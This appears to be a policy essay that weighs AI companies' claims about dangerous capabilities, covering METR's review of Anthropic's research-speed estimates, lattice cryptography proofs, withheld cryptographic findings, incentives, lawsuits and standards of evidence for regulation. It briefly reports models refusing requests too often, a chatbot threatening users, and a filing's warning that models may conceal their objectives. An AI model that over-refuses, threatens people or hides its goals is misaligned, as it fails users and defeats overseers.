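METR found that most of the alternatives in the second row fitted the data about equally well. It said the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

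A single jump could also look like faster growth. If progress had continued at 15 points a year and one model had added 14 points at once, the year's gain would still be 29, but the next year's would fall back to 15. The public models alone fit this explanation fairly well, with Mythos Preview as the jump. The unreleased models make it less likely because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, later ones stayed on the steeper line. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which also fit the data quite well. There are too few published points to tell whether that reading or METR's is right.

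METR based its conclusion on more than the index, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The team was not unanimous, and METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is subjective. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher described trying many ideas that people would once have skipped because each took a day or two to code, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

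Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This need not conflict with an overall doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simple model. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Part of progress comes from more training compute, which has not sped up, so for overall progress to double, better methods must arrive roughly two to three times as fast. If discovering methods depends equally on labour (L) and on computing for experiments (C), then

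rate of discovery ∝ √(L × C).

If C stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra's final estimate is about ten, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. This agrees with the staff's figure, but the agreement is only weak support because Cotra's inputs are guesses and the staff voted with emoji on a work chat.

### What readers lose to redaction

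Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

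METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but can't assess it themselves. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different team with the same access might have settled on another number. The public can check that a doubling is consistent with the index, but has to trust METR's judgement to prefer "about two" to 1.4.

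Anthropic also controlled which questions METR could pursue. Partway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

### The August report and the threshold

The private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which METR had access to, included details that the public version left out. Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

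The public sentence was true of the central estimate but left the wrong impression, because a gap of 0.03 is meaningless when the uncertainty is several tenths in either direction. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

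As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR uses a slightly different baseline, Anthropic's average pace over a set period. If that period was unusually slow, METR's ratio is higher than the one the policy calls for. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

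In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended S-1 of 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Expectation is enough under the policy, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without accepting METR's estimate of the past year. On the evidence METR saw, the August claim was understated, but outsiders cannot measure by how much.

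### Proofs that anyone can check

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Outsiders could examine the papers' claims in full. The news site The Record reported that an internal Claude model had produced the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

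A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. In one common form of the problem, an attacker knows A and b and has to find the secret s from

b = As + e (mod q),

where e is a set of small random errors and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Without the errors, school algebra would solve it. Some systems give A a repeating structure, which makes them more efficient but gives an attacker more to exploit. The US standards agency, NIST, chose structured lattices for ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Anthropic's attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the work grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than it does for an exponential attack.

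The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the definitions and rules. If the check passes, the theorem is true, so readers don't need to trust Anthropic about the proof. People still have to read the formal statement to make sure it describes the problem they care about. The check also can't show how much human help the model had.

Nor does a true theorem say whether anyone's data is in danger. It describes how an attack's cost grows, while a system in use has one fixed size. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³):

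| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^256 steps | 2^1,000 steps |
| 16,384 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^2,744 steps |

The new attack is much better on the large problem but far worse on the small one. If the systems in use have a size of 1,024, it poses no immediate threat to them, but it undermines the plan to make them safer by making them bigger.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reviewed Anthropic's results in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Several members had received the results from Anthropic two weeks before publication. The panel found that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and, against the current NIST standards, vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from practical. It expects improvements to the attack soon but does not know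 whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum systems, choose the highest security level they can support, and consider combining methods that rest on different mathematics. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes the work in similar terms.

On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST has a stake in the answer because it issued those standards, but CIRG had reached the same view, and any cryptographer can now redo the cost estimate from the published papers.

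Anthropic also said in the release that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG counted the second finding, together with theorems in the papers that strengthen the foundations of unstructured systems, as meaningful evidence for those systems. Outsiders can verify the theorems, but not how hard the model looked for an attack.

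### Findings the companies withheld

Within a week, a much more worrying claim appeared with almost no evidence. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the systems or describe the weaknesses. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported the findings to the US government, which on 2 December had called for a faster move to post-quantum systems.

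According to Digg, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause, though the companies said they had restricted access to the findings. They defended the research by arguing that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but outside cryptographers can't confirm a weakness or find its limits without seeing it.

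Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent. But the same companies issued both the warning and the reassurance, and the lack of an "immediate" threat does not rule out an adversary recording encrypted messages now to read them later.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the findings are serious. The government acted after seeing them, and both companies have brought forward the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive step to take if there were no threat. But outsiders cannot yet test the claim. The government has not published its assessment, and it is unclear from the statement whether the companies found the same weakness, so their agreement is not a replication.

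Some tests would be possible even if the method stayed secret. The companies could publish hashes of their findings now, as Anthropic does for software flaws, for outsiders to check later. If an attack were practical to run, a company could also prove it by decrypting a message that an outsider had chosen and encrypted, without revealing how. A purely theoretical attack can't be demonstrated this way, so someone would have to read the proof. The companies could show it to a few cryptographers in confidence, as Anthropic did with the lattice results two weeks before publishing them.

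## Incentives to exaggerate and to understate

When outsiders cannot test a claim, as with the cryptographic weaknesses, they tend to ask what the claimant gains from it. That is reasonable, but a motive is weak evidence. In an invented example, a company would announce a dangerous capability 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. For someone who initially thought the claim 50% likely to be true, the announcement would raise that probability to 75%. If an approaching share sale doubled the chance of announcing a capability that was not real to 60%, the announcement would raise the probability only to 60%.

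If an outside test then produces a result that is 20 times as likely under a true claim as under a false one, the probability rises to 98% without the share sale and 97% with it. After a good test, motives that mattered a good deal beforehand make very little difference.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check the model without being able to run it. A month later OpenAI set up a company to raise money from investors, and in July Microsoft put in $1 billion. In August two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version, built with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released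 the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The warning was too strong for that model, since a copy of similar size had circulated for more than two months without visible harm. It may still have been sincere. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then senior staff at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic and gave similar warnings there. Their repeated warnings could reflect either a marketing habit or a belief they had held for seven years.

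Much more money was at stake when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company was worth about $380 billion and was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that holding the model back "could pay off in the long run". *Anthropic’s Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, who asked whether the vague announcement was meant to attract investment. Anthropic raised money in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to the Tech Trenches blog essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Its revenue was also growing very fast, so nobody can say how much of the rise in valuation came from the announcement.

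Anthropic also sold access to the model as a remedy for the danger it had described. AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* gives the price as $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* describes Anthropic giving more organisations access before its share sale.

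The best-known accusation that the claims were marketing came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl. In May 2026, after the scan had turned up one minor vulnerability, he wrote that the hype about Mythos "so far was primarily marketing". Later that month, *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) described the project as receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024.

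Stenberg had little to gain from playing the model down. He sells support contracts for curl, and he admitted to envying projects that received funding after a disastrous bug. But his evidence came from a single program. It could not show why Anthropic had publicised the model, and a claim can be good marketing and still be true. Tests on AISI's ranges and the exploit benchmarks later supported the claim of a large advance, while no comparable evidence ever supported the fears about GPT-2.

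### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to a post by Clark, and he blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought harmed startups. Sacks has an interest of his own, since he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies (Gizmodo, *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*).

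If Anthropic wanted to capture the regulators, it would probably favour rules that burden its smaller rivals more than itself. Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds would protect startups, according to The Decoder. Anthropic endorsed a California law whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which counts against the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei said in August 2026 that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down leading AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported. But a large company can still gain from rules with thresholds, because a growing rival will eventually cross the threshold and have fewer lawyers to help it comply. Anthropic has also supported limits on chip exports, which hold back its Chinese competitors.

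Sacks has wavered about the motive. In March 2026 he allowed that it might be ideological rather than commercial, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. Knowing the motive would not show whether the models are dangerous. If they are, a rule could be justified even though the company that asked for it also profits.

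### Reasons to understate

A company that reports a dangerous capability may have to pay for stricter safeguards, which annoy customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards on Mythos and Fable because customers had complained that the models refused requests too often. Anthropic had also required customers to let it store their data for safety monitoring, and was replacing that rule with a system that did not need the data.

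Competition makes these consequences harder for a company to accept. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company no longer thought unilateral commitments made sense. A company that no longer has to pause development, the most expensive consequence of crossing a threshold, has less reason to deny crossing one. But outsiders also lose much of their protection when it does cross one.

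Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled its speed of research is the best-documented understatement. A smaller example followed in November, described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compares two documents that Anthropic dated a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the more worrying one. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, accuses the company of missing the deadline in its own policy for discussing the risks of Mythos Preview.

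Anthropic has also rated risks higher than it had to, even in the same August report that was too reassuring about another risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and described a stronger model that it did not plan to release. According to Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more cautious rating because it was less certain. It did this while preparing to sell shares, so it does not hide every danger from investors.

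### Share sales and lawsuits

The tension is clearest in Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster. It also warned that it might become less able to measure whether its models were aligned, because they had become better at concealing their objectives.

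Investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, so lawyers list almost everything, and it would be a mistake to read these warnings as admissions. Some readers thought the filing too mild. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing said little about risks to everyone else.

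The State of AI had described Anthropic's dilemma beforehand. A frank account would give plaintiffs' lawyers a useful document, while a mild one would contradict a senior Anthropic safety researcher who had publicly warned of the danger.

Plaintiffs soon used such warnings in court. On 12 November four nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. The complaint relies heavily on statements by the companies' leaders, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). It quotes a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) adds Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly"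 and Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction".

A company can be sued for denying a danger as well as for warning of one. Florida sued OpenAI in June under its law against deceptive practices, accusing the company of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). Bot Mutiny also mentions a suit that accuses four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI down.

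These suits could lead executives to say less, but it is too early to tell. On 5 December, three weeks after the nonprofits sued, Anthropic and OpenAI still disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

### Security firms, academics and campaigners

Security firms gain when customers fear AI attacks, but lose if customers think only one company's model can stop them. Safe Security's employees helped write the withdrawn paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware attacks, a claim that would help sell almost any defensive product. Aisle had the opposite interest in April, and its first test made small models look better than they were because it left out the repaired code. Semgrep then tested the same two flaws and emphasised how badly public models did without hints. Aisle and Semgrep are in the same business but reached nearly opposite conclusions, which suggests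 commercial interest alone doesn't predict what a firm will report.

Academics can gain citations and grants from a striking result, even though they usually have nothing to sell. Fang and colleagues put "autonomously exploit" in the title of their 2024 paper, although their experiment could not rule out that GPT-4 had looked up the exploits. Scepticism can also build a reputation. Marcus, a retired professor who owes much of his public profile to his criticism of language models, called Mythos Preview's improvement incremental. That description is hard to reconcile with the model's roughly tenfold lead over its predecessor on ExploitGym.

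Safety and campaigning groups depend on donors who share their worries. The title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) refers to AI systems that "Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks". The cyberattacks are well documented, but no published trial has shown AI enabling anyone to make a biological weapon. The plaintiffs also have a legal reason to describe the harm as immediate. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves, and these groups say they had to divert resources from other work.

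Such groups have less to gain from playing a danger down, except when they need a company's cooperation to do their research.

### Evaluators who need the companies

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts remained about the field's independence. METR and AISI take no fees from the companies they test but depend on them for access. Scale AI, which co-produced the study of novices answering biology questions, sells services to AI developers. Evaluators may have reason to understate dangers, because a company they embarrass may not give them its next model. They may also have reason to exaggerate, because it may be hard to justify their budgets if they never find anything alarming.

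The clearest documented conflict of interest concerns mathematics rather than a dangerous capability. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard problems compiled by Epoch AI. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of it. Epoch AI had agreed to keep this confidential, and later admitted that it should have been more open. Despite OpenAI's funding, Epoch AI reported a score of only about 10% when it tested the released version of o3 four months after the announcement. The two scores may differ partly because OpenAI used more computing power and a different set of problems.

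Experimental evidence from another field indicates that such conflicts matter. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors falsely reported that a factory met the standard about 80% less often than auditors under the usual arrangement. AI evaluators may be more scrupulous, and many care more about safety than about fees, but most still work on terms that the company they evaluate has agreed to.

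### The press and governments

News organisations compete for readers, and a surprising headline can exaggerate in either direction. Many reported the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run as though it were typical, while The Decoder's headline announced that the "myth" of Mythos had crumbled, although the article itself was more careful. Amodei estimated a 10% to 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly", which could fall short of extinction, but Nolan described this as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Some publishers also have a financial stake, since the Associated Press licenses its archive to OpenAI and The New York Times is suing the company, though neither fact shows that the coverage is biased.

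Governments want to protect the public, but also to outcompete other countries. According to Tuoi Tre News, the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears falling behind China. This fear gives officials a reason to understate dangers. Officials can also have reasons to exaggerate dangers. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a security risk. Nolan reports that a federal district court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

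That dispute also suggests that Anthropic cares about more than short-term revenue, since it accepted the loss of federal business and told investors that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm". But it refused certain uses of its models, which isn't the same as issuing a warning about their abilities that would lose it money.

### Telling bias from honest error

Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, while biased ones should mostly fall on the side that pays. Anthropic has published enough for a rough check:

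| Figure or method that outsiders questioned or Anthropic corrected | Effect |
|---|---|
| Severity ratings for flaws found by Mythos Preview | Overstated hacking ability |
| Duplicates in the count of flaws | Overstated hacking ability |
| "Thousands of requests per second" in the 2025 espionage campaign | Overstated hacking ability |
| Count of CVEs credited to the company | Understated hacking ability |
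| Score on AI research tasks, less than half of METR's for an older model | Understated research ability |
| Missing survey answer recorded as a "no" | Understated research ability |
| AI's effect on research speed "not yet" a factor of 2 | Understated research ability |

Six of the seven errors favored the developer, since exaggerated hacking ability could attract customers and understated research ability could keep a model below a threshold. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, six or more would have favored the developer about 6% of the time. This is suggestive, but outsiders look hardest for errors that favor a company, so the list is not a fair sample. Some of these differences may not be errors, because VulnCheck counted CVEs more broadly than Anthropic did and METR's test was not strictly comparable.

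It is also too easy to decide in hindsight whether a company stood to gain from exaggerating or understating. OpenAI advertised its "automated research intern", presumably because fast research impresses investors, and Anthropic, which also has investors, could have the same incentive. A fair test would require deciding which direction was profitable before anyone checked the figures, and would include claims that turned out to be accurate.

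Comparing what a company believed with what it published is more informative. The private version of Anthropic's report on its research speed in August said that the company might plausibly have passed a factor of 2, but the public version left this out. The company therefore knew about the uncertainty. This doesn't prove that it meant to mislead readers, since it may have thought its central estimate was enough. Corrections count in a company's favour, and Anthropic withdrew the "per second" claim and lowered its totals when it found duplicates.

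### What a misleading statement costs

Securities law gives companies a strong reason to be careful about their claims once they sell shares to the public. Investors who buy in the offering can sue over a false statement or an important omission in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The protection that US law gives listed companies for their forecasts doesn't cover an initial public offering. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission also fined two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI.

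This check is one-sided because it protects investors who pay too much for shares. They can complain that a company exaggerated its technology or hid a danger, but they are much less likely to sue because it made its product sound too dangerous. The exception would be a warning that raised the share price by making the product sound powerful, which a court would find hard to distinguish from honest caution.

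California's law also punishes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation and an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. Investigations may deter companies more than the fine does. According to Bot Mutiny, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

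Outsiders often need an employee to tell them that a public statement differs from what the company knows. The California law protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks. Before 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it. Staff now speak more openly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%.

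Reputation best keeps a company's claims accurate when the same people check them repeatedly. After Anthropic's scanner labelled dozens of ordinary bugs in curl as vulnerabilities, Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the reports stayed so trivial. Outside Anthropic, only METR can check the company's private estimates of research speed, and only when Anthropic gives it access.

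## What evidence policymakers should require

Lawmakers often have to decide before anyone outside a company has tested its claim, and they disagree about how much evidence a rule needs. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have required developers to assess the risks of their most powerful models and submit to outside audits before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

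### Whether rules should wait

The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that a government should have strong evidence of a risk before it adopts a far-reaching policy. A strict rule imposes needless burdens if the danger doesn't exist, and it may target the wrong step in an attack even if the danger does. Much of their case concerns *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. If an attacker's hardest step is buying biological materials, rules for the suppliers will also stop attackers who never use AI.

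*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence favours inaction, because companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, since plaintiffs can use internal memos in court.

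A clean record is weak evidence too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while *process* regulation governs how they work, for example by making them document their tests and report incidents. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, and a nutrition label requirement is process. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process measures, including registration of models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

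By 2025 the two camps agreed on most of the immediate steps. That July, a larger group led by Bommasani warned that the tobacco industry had exploited inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and urged governments to help produce evidence instead of waiting for it. Both groups want developers and outsiders to test models before release, and they want more public disclosure and reports of harm after release. Bommasani's group also wants legal protection, called a "safe harbour", for researchers who test models in good faith. To measure misuse, researchers often have to get around a model's safeguards, which breaks the company's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

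There is still disagreement about how much caution the remaining uncertainty justifies. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible". That is reasonable when a company only has to fill in a form, but less reasonable when it has to undergo an outside assessment. Anthropic can afford to support an outside review that lasts as long as METR's, but a small company might struggle to do so.

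Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the 2024 article's authors had undisclosed industry ties, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies. The 2025 article disclosed several of its authors' company positions. These interests are a reason to check the argument about marginal risk, but they don't refute it.

### How much evidence each measure needs

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the same standard of evidence can't suit every rule. Suppose that an official thinks a capability is 30% likely to be real. The company would announce it 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. An outside test would detect a real capability 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

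new odds = old odds × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if not real)

| | Multiply the odds by | Odds | Chance that the capability is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| After the announcement | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| If the test is then positive | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 72 to 7 | 91% |
| If the test is negative instead | 0.2 / 0.9 = 2/9 | 2 to 7 | 22% |

The calculation assumes that the test would not repeat the company's mistakes. If the testers used the company's own tasks and those tasks were too easy, a positive result would add much less evidence.

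A measure is worth taking if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If it costs C and would prevent harm worth B when the capability is real, the chance p has to satisfy

p × B > C, or p > C/B.

Suppose that limiting a model to vetted customers for two months costs $30 million and would prevent $100 million of harm. The restriction is worthwhile above 30%. A permanent ban on release costs $750 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, so it is worthwhile only above 75%. The table gives the expected net benefit of each:

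| Chance that the capability is real | Two-month restriction | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | −$8 million | −$528 million |
| 56% | +$26 million | −$188 million |
| 91% | +$61 million | +$161 million |

The announcement alone is enough to justify the restriction but not the ban, because the official can easily correct a mistaken restriction. The ban becomes the better choice if a test is positive, and the official should lift the restriction if it is negative.

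The official should be willing to pay up to about $53 million for the test. Without it, the best choice is the restriction, worth $26 million on average. With it, the official would impose the ban after a positive result, which would happen 49% of the time, and do nothing after a negative one. That policy is worth about $80 million on average. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million.

These conclusions depend on the size of the harm. If the ban would prevent $10 billion of harm instead of $1 billion, it would be worthwhile at any chance above 7.5%, even after the negative test. Much of the dispute about evidence is therefore about how large the harm would be. People who fear a catastrophe can reasonably act on weaker evidence than people who expect limited damage. But anyone can justify any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, so advocates should have to defend their estimate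 of the harm as well as its probability.

The quality of the test matters most when the result is negative. If the testers used a poor scaffold and would detect a real capability only 40% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance from 56% to just 46%, and the restriction would still be worthwhile. An official who reads only "testers found no dangerous capability" can't tell whether the chance is 22% or 46%.

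Bommasani's group proposes that governments decide in advance how they will respond to each result, as they do in some fiscal and disaster policy. People who disagree about when models will become dangerous may still agree on what to do if a model reaches a particular score.

### What a test report should contain

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability. Some of them work for METR and SecureBio, which run or design such tests, and Bommasani is a co-author. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and nonprofits. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, though some apply only to particular kinds of test:

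| Group | Examples of what a report must state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The kind of attacker, the ability they would need and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, who wrote the answers and how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, its active safeguards, and the prompts and tools |
| Performance | The average score, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
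| Comparison | How people did on the same test, who they were and how they differed from the model's conditions |
| Interpretation | What result would have changed the conclusion, and any serious disagreement about it |

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing otherwise. The most useful criterion for policymakers covers scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. To earn half a point, the developer must say whether any score would be strong evidence either way. To earn the full point, it must give the scores, justify them and state whether it chose them before running the test.

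McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer says in advance that a model scoring below 60% almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting ability, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence of danger and would lead to further tests.

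OpenAI's 2025 report on o3, which gave no failing score, would have been much easier to judge in this form.

The STREAM standard covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could get full marks for an honest account of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use the score to judge whether a model is safe. They designed the standard for question-and-answer tests and give only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. A lawmaker who adopted STREAM unchanged would therefore get better reports of question-and-answer tests, which are the weakest evidence of what people can do in a laboratory.

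### Matching the materials to the claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues make a broader proposal for NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences. Authors would have to list every safety claim in a paper, along with the version of the model they tested, the test conditions and the main uncertainties. They would also have to provide the materials that a reviewer needs to check each type of claim:

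| Example of a claim | What the authors would provide |
|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful requests | The requests, the scoring rules and the model version |
| Training reduced toxic answers by 80% | The training settings, the original model and the tests |
| Testers found no dangerous help with weapons | The protocol, the scope of the test, and the threshold with its justification |
| The model resists 99% of attempts to get around its safeguards | The attempts, the scoring rules and the model version |
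| The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The method, the scoring criteria and the testers' qualifications |

The strength of a claim would depend on who could check it. A claim with public materials could count as ordinary evidence. If the materials were too dangerous to publish but a confidential panel could examine them, the claim would count as strong but qualified evidence. If even the panel could not see them, the claim could serve as background but not as evidence that a model was below a danger threshold.

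Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with the list of claims, which needs no new institution. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review at most five papers. This pilot is realistic but far too small for the number of claims companies now make.

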